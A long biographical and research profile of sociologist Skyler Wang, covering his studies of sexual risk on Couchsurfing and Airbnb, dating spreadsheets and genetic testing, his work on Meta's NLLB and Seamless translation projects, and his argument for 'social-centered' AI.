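# Skyler Wang, sociologist of AI: career and research from UC Berkeley to Meta FAIR and McGill University

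## Career and early research on digital platforms

Skyler Wang is a sociologist who studies artificial intelligence (AI) and digital platforms. He is an assistant professor of sociology at McGill University in Montreal, where he directs the Social-Centered AI lab, and a research scientist at Handshake AI, a company that recruits experts to make training data for AI developers. Before that he worked at Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) on systems that translate text and speech, especially for languages that earlier tools had neglected. His own research began with online dating and websites that help travellers find strangers' homes to stay in.

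### Education and posts

The evidence for his first degrees is thin. The Org's *Skyler Wang*, an entry in a directory of company staff, lists an honours BA in sociology from the University of British Columbia (UBC) and an MA from the University of California, Berkeley, but his McGill profiles mention neither. His link with UBC is also supported by WPR's *Skyler Wang*, a short biography from Wisconsin's public radio network, according to which he taught a course there on the sociology of online dating in 2016. He was a PhD candidate at Berkeley by January 2018, when the American broadcaster NPR interviewed him for *What Makes Us Click* (2018), part of a radio series named, with his permission, after the UBC course. His current faculty page, McGill University's *Skyler Wang*, dates the PhD to 2023.

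He was working with Meta's researchers before he finished it. An online bibliography of his computing papers, also titled *Skyler Wang*, begins in 2022 with the first paper from No Language Left Behind, Meta's project for translating text among about 200 languages. An earlier McGill University profile lists his job title at FAIR as "AI Sociologist," and the current one lists it as research scientist.

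Wang most likely moved to McGill in 2024. A paper of his from that April still gives a Berkeley address, and his McGill affiliation was appearing in print by October. His later work with Meta is less clear. Both McGill profiles list FAIR as a past position, but one aggregator of professional profiles gives him a part-time post at Meta from July 2025, so he may have gone back for a while. *Omnilingual ASR*, a November 2025 Meta paper on speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, lists him as an author, but it could have come out after he left. The university's page is the better guide to his present position, and it lists Handshake AI as his current post and Meta as a previous one.

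A sociologist can help an AI lab study whether the speakers of a language want a translation tool and who is harmed by its mistakes, which engineers can't measure by scoring translations against a reference text. The earlier McGill University profile describes Wang's task as evaluating the social impact of technology to inform engineering, design and policy. Much of this falls under responsible AI, which means work inside AI development on fairness, safety, privacy and social effects. He co-wrote a paper on privacy in sign-language translation, where the training material is video of people's faces and hands, and another on bias in software that detects toxic speech. He also studies how people in machine learning come to accept something as knowledge.

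### Paid and unpaid hospitality

Wang wrote his largest study of platforms alone, so it shows his own reasoning more clearly than his AI papers, most of which have several authors and sometimes dozens. *How Platform Exchange and Safeguards Matter* (Wang 2024) compares the sexual risks that women face as guests on Airbnb and Couchsurfing. Both websites match travellers with people who have a spare bed, but Airbnb guests pay, while Couchsurfing hosts take guests in for free. Couchsurfing relied for years on donations and optional fees, then began charging every member a small subscription in May 2020.

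Sociologists call an exchange *negotiated* when the two sides agree on terms beforehand, and *binding* when a third party enforces the agreement. An Airbnb stay is both, because the guest and host agree on the room, dates and price, and Airbnb takes the payment and confirms the booking. In a *reciprocal* exchange, such as a gift, one person gives something without knowing whether, when or how much the other will give back. Wang draws on the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who held that a gift always carries an obligation to give something in return. A Couchsurfing guest therefore owes the host something from the start, but discussing how much would spoil the generosity, and the guest has no other place to sleep that night.

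The other half of the argument concerns safeguards, the impersonal protections that make people willing to deal with strangers. Airbnb adds up to 14.2 per cent to a guest's bill and charges hosts 3 per cent. These fees bring in over three billion dollars a year and help pay for refunds, rebookings and a 24-hour support line. Couchsurfing brings in about four million dollars a year and offers few such protections.

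Wang interviewed 40 women who had used both Couchsurfing and Airbnb. He had interviewed 96 Couchsurfers in 19 countries between 2016 and 2021, and he selected 26 of them who had already brought up sexual risk on both platforms. He interviewed 15 of these women again and added 14 new participants, for 55 interviews in all. He asked the women some direct questions about the two sites and, to keep the comparison fair, asked about Airbnb stays in which the host was present. The participants' average age was 27, and most were white and heterosexual. Wang and a research assistant coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

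| | Airbnb | Couchsurfing |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier when searching for a place | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Riskier in person | 2 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Puts guests under more sexual pressure | 1 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Felt obligation to spend time with the host (mean) | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Reported sexual violence to the platform | 3 of 4 | 3 of 26 |
| Received compensation after reporting | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

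The mean of 0.9 for felt obligation cannot be right as printed, because the paper gives the scale as 1 to 5. The gap between the two sites is so wide that the error hardly affects the finding.

Airbnb users look for a property and compare price, location and amenities, much as they would when shopping, while Couchsurfers look for a person and read profiles and references closely. One woman told Wang that she avoids any man who hosts only women, and another described the pressure a guest may feel to undress when a male host's profile says he is a nudist. Choosing badly also has worse consequences on Couchsurfing, because a guest who falls out with the host may have nowhere to sleep.

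An Airbnb guest owes the host nothing beyond the bill during the stay, and participants said this made it easier to refuse company, or to accept it because they wanted it. Some Airbnb hosts did take a woman's willingness to chat as a sign of sexual interest, because she had no duty to talk to them. But most of the women who received unwanted advances there managed to end them, sometimes by simply closing the bedroom door. On Couchsurfing, participants found similar encounters harder to refuse and harder to interpret afterwards. One woman turned down her host's demand that they share a bed, spent an awkward breakfast with him, and let him kiss her the next night to ease the tension. She said it had not felt non-consensual, but it had not felt good either. Another doubted that she would have gone home with two or three of her hosts if she had met them in a bar. Wang's main contribution is to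 show how feeling indebted to a host who charges nothing can blur consent even when nobody makes a threat.

After an assault, women using Airbnb turned to the company as customers, wanting a safe room quickly, a refund and some action against the host. Couchsurfers mostly assumed that Couchsurfing could do nothing for them. They looked for another bed on their own, and some left the host a public negative reference, a serious penalty on a site where nearly all references are positive. Women on both platforms rarely reported assaults to the police.

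Wang distinguishes Airbnb's help from justice. One survivor asked a company representative whether she should go to the police, and the representative avoided the question and offered a free stay elsewhere. Another discovered weeks after her complaint that her host was a registered sex offender. The second case suggests that guests can easily overestimate how well Airbnb protects them. Guests felt safe partly because they assumed that the company vets its hosts, yet only four of the 40 could describe the background checks.

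Wang's study gives strong evidence of what these women felt and did, but weak evidence of how often violence happens. He writes at one point that sexual violence occurs more frequently on Couchsurfing, although his limitations section puts the prevalence of non-consensual encounters outside the study's scope, which is the safer reading. He recruited many participants through Couchsurfing, and in the wider study he approached some people because they had spoken publicly about harassment or assault. The paper also does not include a count of the nights the women had spent on each site. For these reasons, the figures of 26 survivors on one platform and four on the other cannot be turned into rates.

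Airbnb has both payment and safeguards while Couchsurfing has neither, so comparing the two sites cannot fully separate the effects of each. Wang sees payment and safeguards as connected, since fees fund protection, but he cites the classified-ads site Craigslist as a place where people pay each other and still carry all the risk. Some Couchsurfers he interviewed had paid the site a verification or membership fee, but they thought of it as a donation or an entrance charge that bought them no protection, which suggests that payment alone did not make them feel safe. It is unclear whether a better-funded Couchsurfing with a staffed emergency line would close the gap with Airbnb, because a support line would not remove the sense of debt.

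Wang proposes that Couchsurfing warn a woman before she writes to a man who has hosted only women, and that it match people in an emergency with verified hosts nearby. He also suggests that new members read a page about common risky situations and ways out of them. He concedes that such measures focus on the people at risk instead of the perpetrators, and he wants platforms to identify and bar offenders as well.

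A separate study of the same two platforms, the Community Data Science Collective's *What we lose when we move from social to market exchange*, supports part of Wang's account. It reports that some participants welcomed the market's shift of power towards guests as a gain in safety and trust. It also warns that paid platforms may shut out poorer travellers, a drawback Wang says less about. The two findings are related, since in Wang's interviews, too, the women on tight budgets had the fewest ways to leave a bad host.

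Wang planned to take the subject further in a first book, "Sharing Bodies in the Sharing Economy". The earlier McGill University profile describes a monograph that draws on over a hundred interviews with Couchsurfing members to examine how they handle reciprocity and sexual ambiguity in a gift economy that starts online and continues in someone's home. Its thesis, almost word for word the same as the paper's, is that a platform can be so insistently social that it damages the sociability it exists to promote. The book seems likely to have grown out of his dissertation, since the fieldwork overlaps with his years as a doctoral student and the paper's acknowledgments credit several Berkeley sociologists for their suggestions, but neither the profile nor the paper mentions a dissertation. The current faculty page does not mention the book, so its status is uncertain.

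### Dating spreadsheets

In 2025 Wang published "Data Auxiliaries: Making Online Dating 'Work' with Dating Spreadsheets" in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*. Data auxiliaries are improvised records that people keep alongside dating apps to keep track of each other and make online dating "work" for them.

Cosmopolitan's *Genius hack or pathway to loneliness* (2026), an article about the habit, describes one such record. A woman named Molly, then 29, entered every date in a spreadsheet, with the person's name, how they had met, what they did together, how far things went and any problems. After a few months, she saw from the spreadsheet that she had turned down several people after a first date because she did not find them funny, so she went back to her matches on the app Hinge and began to look for humour in the conversations.

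Wang had already discussed this side of dating in the 2018 NPR interview, where he said that people now use lists to work out whom they find attractive, which puts "a very quantitative twist" on something that used to lack one. He warned of "relationshopping", or browsing for partners as if for a handbag and dropping them over trifles such as their hair. But he also credited the technology with making social life more democratic, especially for marginalised groups. As a third-year doctoral student, he told Schelenz, of the University of California's newsroom, that he thought of online dating as an introductory service, after which people should meet as soon as possible.

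The cases in Cosmopolitan suggest that Wang's worry about shopping holds for some spreadsheets but not others. Another woman, Ashara, turned her records into a colour-coded graph and a slide deck, compared the men she was seeing, and committed to her boyfriend partly because he came out so far ahead. That is close to what Wang feared, even if it ended well for her. Molly used her table mainly to examine her own choices, and it relieved her of the feeling that every rejection was her fault. These few cases don't show how common either use is. The philosopher Luke Brunning, who co-directs a research centre on love and relationships at the University of Leeds, sees the trend as a search for control by people who face a great deal of work because of the apps. He adds that at some point they have to relate to each other as human beings, which is messy.

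### Consumer genetic testing

In an earlier study of medicine, Wang had also seen people manage uncertainty on their own. *Medicalizing risk* (Mukherjee, Eby et al., 2022) examined genetic tests that people buy without going through a doctor. Wang, Meghna Mukherjee and Margaret Eby were equal first authors. The team observed five genetics conferences in early 2020 and analysed 52 Reddit threads where customers try to make sense of their results.

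A typical test result is a probability. It tells a healthy person that some disease is more or less likely, but often not what to do about it. Customers helped each other interpret their results on Reddit, while researchers at the conferences treated the uncertainty as a reason to develop further tests and products. Mukherjee and colleagues call this "productive uncertainty". Each group gives the other a reason to continue, and together they turn risk into a kind of illness that a person without symptoms is supposed to monitor and manage.

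The expert sample leans towards business. Three of the five conferences were parts of a single industry event in San Francisco, attended by pharmaceutical representatives, analysts and marketing staff, with few academics. Such a group would be expected to be enthusiastic about new products, and academic geneticists or family doctors might have been more doubtful.

The paper matters to Wang's later career chiefly because he wrote it with Eby, then a fellow sociologist at Berkeley. It is their earliest joint work on his McGill publication lists. Within a year, he, Eby and Ned Cooper had written the first version of their argument for a "social-centered" AI.

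## Responsible machine translation at Meta

Wang's two main projects at Meta were No Language Left Behind (NLLB), which released its translation model in 2022, and Seamless, which added speech. He worked on both as a sociologist in a team of mostly computer scientists and linguists.

### Why most languages are hard to translate

A translation model learns from *bitext*, pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Bitext is plentiful for English and French but scarce for most languages. In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) call a language low-resource if fewer than a million publicly available pairs link it to any other language in the project; 150 of their 204 languages meet that definition. For many of these, the main source of bitext is the Bible, so a model learns little about modern subjects such as football or tax.

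Training one model on many languages helps up to a point. What the model learns from one language carries over to related languages, but unrelated languages compete for the same capacity. A model trained repeatedly on the same small set of sentences also starts to memorise them.

### What speakers wanted

The NLLB team interviewed 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages by video, for about an hour and a half each. More than half feared that their languages would decline without a sustained effort to keep them in use. Some blamed the appeal of English-language media, and others blamed the need for English to get a good job. The interviewees hoped translation would help people read and write in their own languages, and they often mentioned Wikipedia. A Tigrinya speaker described language as a barrier to education and work in Ethiopia.

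Interviewees asked for usable translations more than perfect ones. A Bhojpuri speaker found that correcting a commercial tool's output took longer than translating by hand. A few had seen crude or offensive mistranslations. A Moroccan Arabic speaker worried that a tool for "Arabic" would favour one variety over the rest. Interviewees also expected people with good digital skills to benefit most and to be better at spotting the scams and false news that wider access could bring.

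Most of the 44 interviewees were immigrants in the United States and Europe, and 17 worked in technology. Costa-jussà and colleagues argue that such people keep close ties with home and have heard more criticism of technology, which should make them less likely to idealize it. That is a fair reason to value their criticism, but many spoke fluent English, so they are a poor guide to what someone who speaks only Tigrinya would want.

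The interviews' influence on the finished project is clearest in its use of Wikipedia. The team began its list of candidate languages with those that had a Wikipedia presence, and it later supplied translation models to Wikipedia's editors. The team attempted less than the project's name implied. It left out many languages without a written standard. It also left out languages with extremely few speakers because it had no plan for learning what those communities needed.

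According to the 2022 paper's list of contributions, Wang helped design the interviews, conducted them, and advised on the ethics of translation. Al Youngblood shared the interview work. Wang is one of 14 core contributors, out of 38 named authors, on both the 2022 paper and the shorter version published in *Nature* in 2024. Four other members of the team appear repeatedly in his Meta work: Marta R. Costa-jussà, who worked on toxicity; Jean Maillard, who built the pipeline for filtering training data; Christophe Ropers, who led the linguists; and Francisco Guzmán, who directed the evaluation research and later also worked at Handshake AI.

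### Building the test set and the model

To measure translation quality, the team needed good human translations for comparison. It selected 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage and hired professionals to translate them into every language. Separate reviewers then checked a sample, usually a fifth of the sentences, and sent the work back if it scored below 90 out of 100. Each language took 119 days on average. The resulting dataset, Flores-200, has the same sentences in every language, so researchers can use it to test translation in any of some 40,000 directions, including directly from Hausa to Zulu.

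Professional translation is far too slow to supply training data on the scale a model needs, so the team mined the web. A classifier sorted web text by language. Another program, LASER3, turned each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with similar meanings lay close together whatever their language. To judge whether sentence *x* and sentence *y* were translations of each other, the team computed:

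score(*x*, *y*) = cos(*x*, *y*) ÷ [Σ cos(*x*, *z*)/2*k* + Σ cos(*y*, *v*)/2*k*]

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The first sum runs over the *k* sentences *z* in the other language that are nearest to *x*, and the second over the *k* sentences *v* nearest to *y*, with *k* set to 4. The denominator is the average similarity of the two sentences to their neighbours. Dividing by it corrects for sentences that lie close to many others, for which a high raw similarity is weak evidence of a match. The team set the threshold at 1.06, so a pair had to be at least 6 per cent more similar than that average.

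*Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) reports that mining produced more than 1.1 billion new sentence pairs for 148 languages. The team also used back-translation, in which an existing model translates text that exists in only one language to supply the missing half of each pair.

The largest NLLB model has 54.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is a *mixture of experts*. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each word or piece of a word to at most two of them. This lets unrelated languages use different parts of the model. In the final layers, the model sent related languages to similar experts. To discourage memorising, the team randomly masked some expert outputs during training and introduced the language pairs most prone to the problem later.

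The reported gain was 44 per cent on BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. The average rose from 16.7 to 24.0 points across about 10,000 translation directions among 101 languages. The comparison was limited to these languages because the best earlier system covered no others, so it excludes the roughly one hundred languages that NLLB added.

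Human ratings are better evidence that the translations were useful, though they covered only 55 of the 40,000 directions. The mean rating was 4.26 on a five-point scale where 3 is acceptable. Four months after the launch, NLLB accounted for 3.8 per cent of machine-assisted translations published on Wikipedia, and editors deleted a smaller share of its articles than of any other service's. Editors deserve some of the credit, since they chose what to translate and corrected the drafts.

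### Errors in the test itself

All the automatic scores depend on Flores, and native speakers have since found serious mistakes in it. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had volunteers review the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and Zulu texts. The volunteers corrected 632 of the 997 sentences (63.4 per cent) in one of the two public Hausa sets. One sentence gave the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood as the Hausa words for "planned" and "parents". Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that someone had used machine translation, since several odd word choices matched Google Translate's, though few whole sentences did. The volunteers corrected only 6.9 per cent of the other Hausa set and between 6 and 7 per cent of the Northern Sotho sentences.

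Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, rechecked the first 50 sentences in four languages. Their annotators judged 34 correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. These counts are rough because each language had only one annotator. Many of the South Azerbaijani faults involve an invisible spacing character that writers use differently, so a more lenient annotator would have accepted more sentences. The Jinghpaw result is harder to dismiss, because 13 of the 50 sentences had errors that made them unfit for use. One of them was meant to describe police asking protesters to clear the road, but the translation described people being told to organise the houses that blocked it.

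The annotators also objected to the English source sentences. Jinghpaw has no settled word for a motor-racing pit stop, and none for spring as a season, because the region does not have four seasons. A test built on such sentences partly measures how well a language can describe life in English-speaking countries.

Taguchi and colleagues then tested how this affects a model. An NLLB model translating Jinghpaw into English scored 13.95 BLEU on Flores but only 2.29 on a collection of Jinghpaw narratives. After further training on narratives from the same collection, it scored 12.95 on the narratives but fell to 5.48 on Flores. Some of the gain must come from training and testing on similar material. The original model also scored 16.66 on simple dialogues, which does not fit their conclusion that it does badly on natural language generally. Still, a developer who looked only at Flores would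 have rejected the model that was better at translating Jinghpaw narratives.

Every system in the 44 per cent comparison was tested on the same flawed sentences, so NLLB's lead over its predecessors probably stands despite these errors. A score for a single language is much less reliable, especially for a small language where few people can check the test. A newer problem is that large language models may have seen Flores sentences during training, in English and in translation, as *From LLM to NMT* (2024) warns. The NLLB team had removed these sentences from its own training data.

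The main response to the critics has been to let them correct the test. The Open Language Data Initiative now maintains Flores as Flores+, and in 2024 it ran a shared task, an open call for researchers to correct the data or add languages. Wang co-wrote the report on the task with Maillard and others. They accepted ten submissions covering 16 languages, and Abdulmumin and colleagues followed the task's translation guidelines for their corrections. This is a sensible but slow way to repair bad translations. The faults in Jinghpaw remained in the November 2024 version. It also doesn't address the remoteness of the texts, because each new language gets a translation of the same English sentences.

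### Added toxicity

Poor translations can also insult people. *Added toxicity* is offensive content that appears in the translation but not in the original. In one NLLB example, the model mistranslated the Northern Kurdish word *Penceya*, meaning "claw", as "penis". In other cases, the model added an offensive word that matched nothing in the original, such as "idiots" in a translation from Wolof.

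The team commissioned lists of offensive words in 200 languages and counted toxicity as added whenever a translation had more listed words than its source. It traced much of the problem to mismatched training pairs, in which one side contained swearing and the other did not. Its filter removed a pair if one side had at least two more listed words than the other. In a trial on ten translation directions, filtering removed about 30 per cent of the training pairs, reduced added toxicity by 5 per cent and improved translation quality by 5 per cent.

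The results varied by language. In translations from English, the number of toxic items fell from 33 to 22 in Samoan, barely changed in Twi (138 to 136) and rose from 14 to 22 in Venetian. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that the detector caught 71 per cent of toxic comments in English but, on average, only 23 per cent in the other languages they tested, using machine-translated comments. A low count for a small language may therefore mean only that its list is poor. Most lists began as translations from American English, so they are bound to miss local insults. The team also acknowledged that others could use the lists for surveillance or censorship.

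### Who controls a language's data

A community may also object to a company using its language at all, however good the translations are. Costa-jussà and colleagues on the NLLB team expected to meet more communities that would resist letting technology firms "they have little ties to" profit from their languages. They listed other downsides: a group that becomes more visible online is easier to watch and censor and more exposed to scams and hate speech, and people with poor internet access fall further behind their neighbours.

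Their answer was to build relationships with local institutions, continue the interviews, and release the data and models freely for non-commercial use. Free release helps researchers who could never afford to build such a system, and it lets outsiders find mistakes, as they did with Flores. But it doesn't settle the objection, because a community that wants a say over who uses its language gains nothing from a licence that lets almost any researcher use it. Mining makes this worse because it uses whatever text is already public and gives speakers no chance to refuse. The interviews and the caution about very small languages show that the team took the problem seriously, but the 44 people interviewed could not consent on behalf of everyone who speaks their 36 languages.

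### Speech translation and Seamless

For Seamless, the team interviewed 34 immigrants in the United States who spoke Mandarin or Spanish and limited English. One described handing a phone to a cashier and waiting for the app while people nearby grew annoyed. All 34 saw a use for real-time translation, and 29 wanted it to keep the speaker's vocal style and intonation. One Mandarin speaker pointed out that without these, sarcasm could cause a misunderstanding.

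*Seamless* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) presents one model that starts translating before the speaker has finished and another that preserves vocal style between English and five other languages. The main model, SeamlessM4T v2, accepts nearly 100 languages as speech or text. The paper lists Wang among about 25 research and engineering leaders, and he led the work on ethics and social impact. *Nature* published an article on the joint speech and text model in 2025.

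A system that copies a voice can also help someone impersonate the speaker, so the team put an inaudible watermark in the generated speech and released a detector that can locate it within a recording. The detector helps identify audio from Seamless, but it can't expose a fake made with a tool that adds no watermark.

The team also ran what it believed to be the first *red-teaming* of machine translation, in which testers try to make a system fail. Twenty-four Meta employees joined five one-hour sessions, and another 30 tried the models in their own time. They used tongue twisters, rare words, medical warnings and angry voices, and the team's linguists corrected mislabelled errors afterwards.

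| Critical errors found | SeamlessM4T v2, text | SeamlessM4T v2, speech | SeamlessExpressive, text | SeamlessExpressive, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 438 | 301 | 1,168 | 1,168 |
| Toxicity | 35 | 22 | 50 | 47 |
| Gender bias | 13 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong numbers, units or dates | 14 | 7 | 33 | 41 |
| All critical errors | 93 | 59 | 168 | 185 |

Toxicity errors were the most common failure in both models. In SeamlessM4T v2, only about a quarter of them added offence, and nearly half removed it. Removing offence can be dangerous too, for instance if a threat is translated as a polite remark. These figures are not error rates for ordinary use, because the testers were trying to provoke errors. They also worked mainly with widely spoken languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Russian, so the exercise provides little evidence about the languages that most needed checking.

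To reduce added toxicity, the team used MinTox, a tool that intervenes while the model is translating. It also trained MuTox, a new detector that works directly on speech and so might catch abuse conveyed by tone of voice. The team evaluated gender bias separately, using a multilingual dataset built for the purpose, to supplement the few cases from red-teaming.

### Sign language, toxic speech and speech recognition

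Three later papers that Wang co-wrote address problems these projects had left open. For *Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale* (2024), Wang, Maillard and others trained a model first on uncaptioned videos with the signers' faces blurred, then on a smaller curated set with translations. The model beat the strongest earlier systems of its kind by more than 3 BLEU points on a standard test of American Sign Language translation. However, blurring removes some of the meaning, because signers use their faces for grammar as well as emotion.

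Detectors of toxic text often flag a harmless sentence just because it mentions a minority group. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2025), Wang, Costa-jussà, Ropers and others labelled mentions of groups in the MuTox recordings and compared detectors that used the audio with detectors that used only text. The detectors that used audio were less biased, especially on ambiguous sentences that human annotators disagreed about. They also found that improving the classifier reduced bias more than improving the transcript did.

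At least 500 of the languages in *Omnilingual ASR* had no speech recogniser before. For 78 per cent of all the languages covered, the paper's largest model gets fewer than one character in ten wrong. It can also attempt a new language from a handful of transcribed recordings, so speakers don't have to wait for Meta to add theirs. This partly answers the complaint about corporate control, although Meta still designed and trained the model.

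### Open translation in 2026

In March 2026, a Meta team that included Costa-jussà, Maillard and Ropers, but not Wang, presented a successor to NLLB that covers more than 1,600 languages. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) report in *Omnilingual MT* that their models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, match or beat a general-purpose language model with 70 billion, which matters where computing power is scarce.

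The figure of 1,600 languages, like NLLB's 44 per cent, needs careful reading. The system gives "non-trivial" results when translating from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, but that is a low bar. By the team's stricter measure, the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well has risen from about 200 to just over 400. Models find it harder to write in a small language than to understand it. Earlier models could often work out the meaning of a sentence but produced something close to gibberish when asked to write one. The new models have reduced that problem but not removed it.

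The tests have improved as well. Alastruey and colleagues wrote a new test set, BOUQuET, from scratch in several languages and extended it to 275, which partly answers the complaint that Flores consists of translated texts about English-speaking life. They also replaced the word lists with a trained toxicity detector that covers 1,600 languages, though they report its accuracy for only 30. They still had to rely on the Bible to test translation from English into 1,560 languages, and it is a poor guide to how well the models would translate a clinic leaflet.

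## The case for social-centered AI

In a 2023 preprint, Wang, Ned Cooper (Australian National University) and Margaret Eby argued that AI developers pay too much attention to individual users and too little to the groups and institutions around them. The journal *Big Data & Society* published the final version, *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, in 2024. Wang and Cooper contributed equally, and the lab Wang directs at McGill takes its name from the idea of social-centered AI.

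They argue that developers mostly judge a model by how it treats the person using it. But groups and institutions can change in ways that the combined effects on individual users don't reveal, and people with the least money and know-how bear more of the burden of adapting. They conclude that labs should add ethnography (long, close observation of how people live and work), involve the communities affected, release systems in stages and keep studying them for years.

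### Two ways to judge an AI system

*Human-centered AI* means designing and evaluating AI around people's needs. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when designers began to treat the human operator as an asset. In the 1990s, some of them extended it to people affected by a technology without using it. The phrase is now widely used, including in the subtitle of the first NLLB paper, but Wang and colleagues argue that in practice it now means only collecting feedback from individuals.

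ChatGPT is their main example. OpenAI assessed the underlying model for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, and after the launch users could give each answer a thumbs up or down. More than 50 outside experts also spent six months testing its successor, GPT-4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these experts came from many fields, but found far more in OpenAI's report about engineering fixes for individual users than about society. They object that this way of aligning a model with human wishes detaches users from their social setting. Users are "farmed for their feedback", in their words, and nobody asks about those users' interactions with other people.

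*Social-centered AI* is their proposal to also judge AI by its effects on groups, institutions and their norms. A group is a set of people with a shared place, identity, culture or social ties. An institution is a lasting system of rules that shapes how people deal with each other, such as the law or the family. They intend social-centered AI to complement the old approach, and they contrast the two on five criteria.

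| | Human-centered AI, as usually practised | Social-centered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Level of analysis | Individuals | Organisations and society |
| People considered | Direct users | Direct and indirect users |
| Relationships studied | Between a person and the AI | Among people, or between people and institutions |
| Main tools | User tests, and fixes for bias, toxicity and false statements | Ethnography, community participation and large-scale statistics |
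| Time frame | Mostly short term | Short and long term |

Essay-writing shows why the level of analysis matters. Every student in a class could be satisfied with the essay a chatbot wrote for them, but their teacher would have lost a way of finding out what they know. Wang and colleagues also refuse to combine ChatGPT's good and bad effects into a verdict on whether it is good for society, because that would hide who benefits and who is harmed.

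### Three cases from 2023

Wang and colleagues chose three stories that the media covered widely between March and May 2023. In one, Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, learned that ChatGPT was generating false claims that he had gone to prison for his part in a bribery scandal he had exposed as a whistleblower. His lawyers sent OpenAI a notice, the first formal step towards a defamation suit, but he abandoned the case, so no court decided whether OpenAI counts as the publisher of what its chatbot writes. Wang and colleagues point out that a prominent person can at least afford a lawyer. A job applicant may never find out that a chatbot has defamed them to an employer.

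This case gives the argument for social-centered AI the least support. ChatGPT made a false statement about one man, the kind of error OpenAI's truthfulness tests were supposed to catch. The only institutional issue is the unresolved question of who is legally responsible.

The case from universities is stronger. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without any tool for recognising its writing, and teachers had to improvise. Two months later it released a detector that, by OpenAI's own figures, caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written text. If AI wrote 20 of 100 essays, the detector would flag about 5 of them (0.26 × 20) and about 7 of the 80 written by students (0.09 × 80). More than half of the accused students would be innocent, and 15 AI-written essays would get through. With these error rates, an accusation is more likely to be right than wrong only if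 AI wrote more than about a quarter of the essays.

OpenAI warned that the tool was not fully reliable, and these figures describe an early detector, not the detectors of 2026. But universities face problems beyond the error rate. Wang and colleagues cite research in which detectors frequently misjudged the work of students who were not native English speakers. They expect that whether an accusation is upheld will depend on how well the student can deal with the institution. Students who could pay $20 a month also got a better version of ChatGPT.

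The last case concerns confidential data at work. In one survey, 70 per cent of workers who used ChatGPT in their jobs had not told their employers. Three Samsung engineers gave ChatGPT internal material, including source code and a request for meeting minutes, and the company banned it. Samsung could consider building its own private chatbot, while a small firm might have had to choose between risking a leak and not using a chatbot. Here, too, a user could be happy with the answer and still create a problem for someone else.

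### Slower releases and more regulation

Wang and colleagues recommend that engineers at large AI labs work with social scientists and affected communities before building anything, and that they be open to building a narrower tool if it would work better. Focus groups with teachers, they suggest, could have warned OpenAI that students would use ChatGPT to write essays. They think OpenAI should have launched ChatGPT with a tool for detecting its text, watermarks, a display of the model's confidence in each answer, and a paid version that kept no user data.

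The next step is a staged release, modelled on drug trials. A lab would first give the system to the groups it is likely to affect most and watch how they use it in real settings. Researchers would then follow institutions over time and compare the outcomes with the lab's predictions. None of this would work, they argue, if the social scientists only advised, so labs would have to give them power over planning, data and evaluation.

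They accept that all this would slow AI down and call that a "necessary trade-off". They cite the columnist Ezra Klein, who wrote that humanity must either adapt faster or make an enforceable collective decision to slow development, and they choose slowing. Their reason is to give institutions time to adapt, not fear that people will lose control of AI. They also want governments to set binding standards, since profit and the race to release first push labs to move faster. Regulation is essential to their position because a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

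In a statement about their own standpoint, Wang and two co-authors say they want to improve how companies deploy AI systems, not abolish the systems, and believe many users could benefit from them. They disclose that two of the three have worked in the research divisions of large technology companies, and add that people harmed by AI might be more critical.

### Do developers look only at users?

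On paper, human-centered AI has always covered more than users. *"AI For Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explains that James Landay, a computer scientist who directs the institute, wants designers to consider users, communities and society. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) quotes a 2020 account that already places AI within "stakeholders, institutions, cultures, norms, and spaces".

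Wang and colleagues themselves cite Landay and concede that "human-centered AI" has many meanings. But they argue that such frameworks give little guidance on how to study social effects, so engineers fall back on what they know how to measure. Landay seems to agree about what happens in practice. *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025), a report by the university MBZUAI on one of his talks, says he had noticed companies designing primarily for the user, and quotes him as saying that the search for better methods is in its "really early days". *Beyond Individual UX* (2025) likewise associates human-centered AI with individual autonomy, and proposes a "group-centered" AI to help people make decisions together. The objection therefore applies more to the label than to the proposal, since someone could adopt every recommendation and still call the result human-centered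 AI.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports the company's tests of the new models in seven areas: catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of AI agents, alignment, the model's own welfare, and capabilities. Social impact is not one of the seven, although many of the tests concern effects on people other than the user. Those on biological weapons are meant to protect the public, and others deal with election integrity, political bias and influence campaigns. But they measure what the model does in a conversation or a trial task, and the test on influence campaigns used simulated people as targets. No area is devoted to what happens to a school or a court once people there start using the model.

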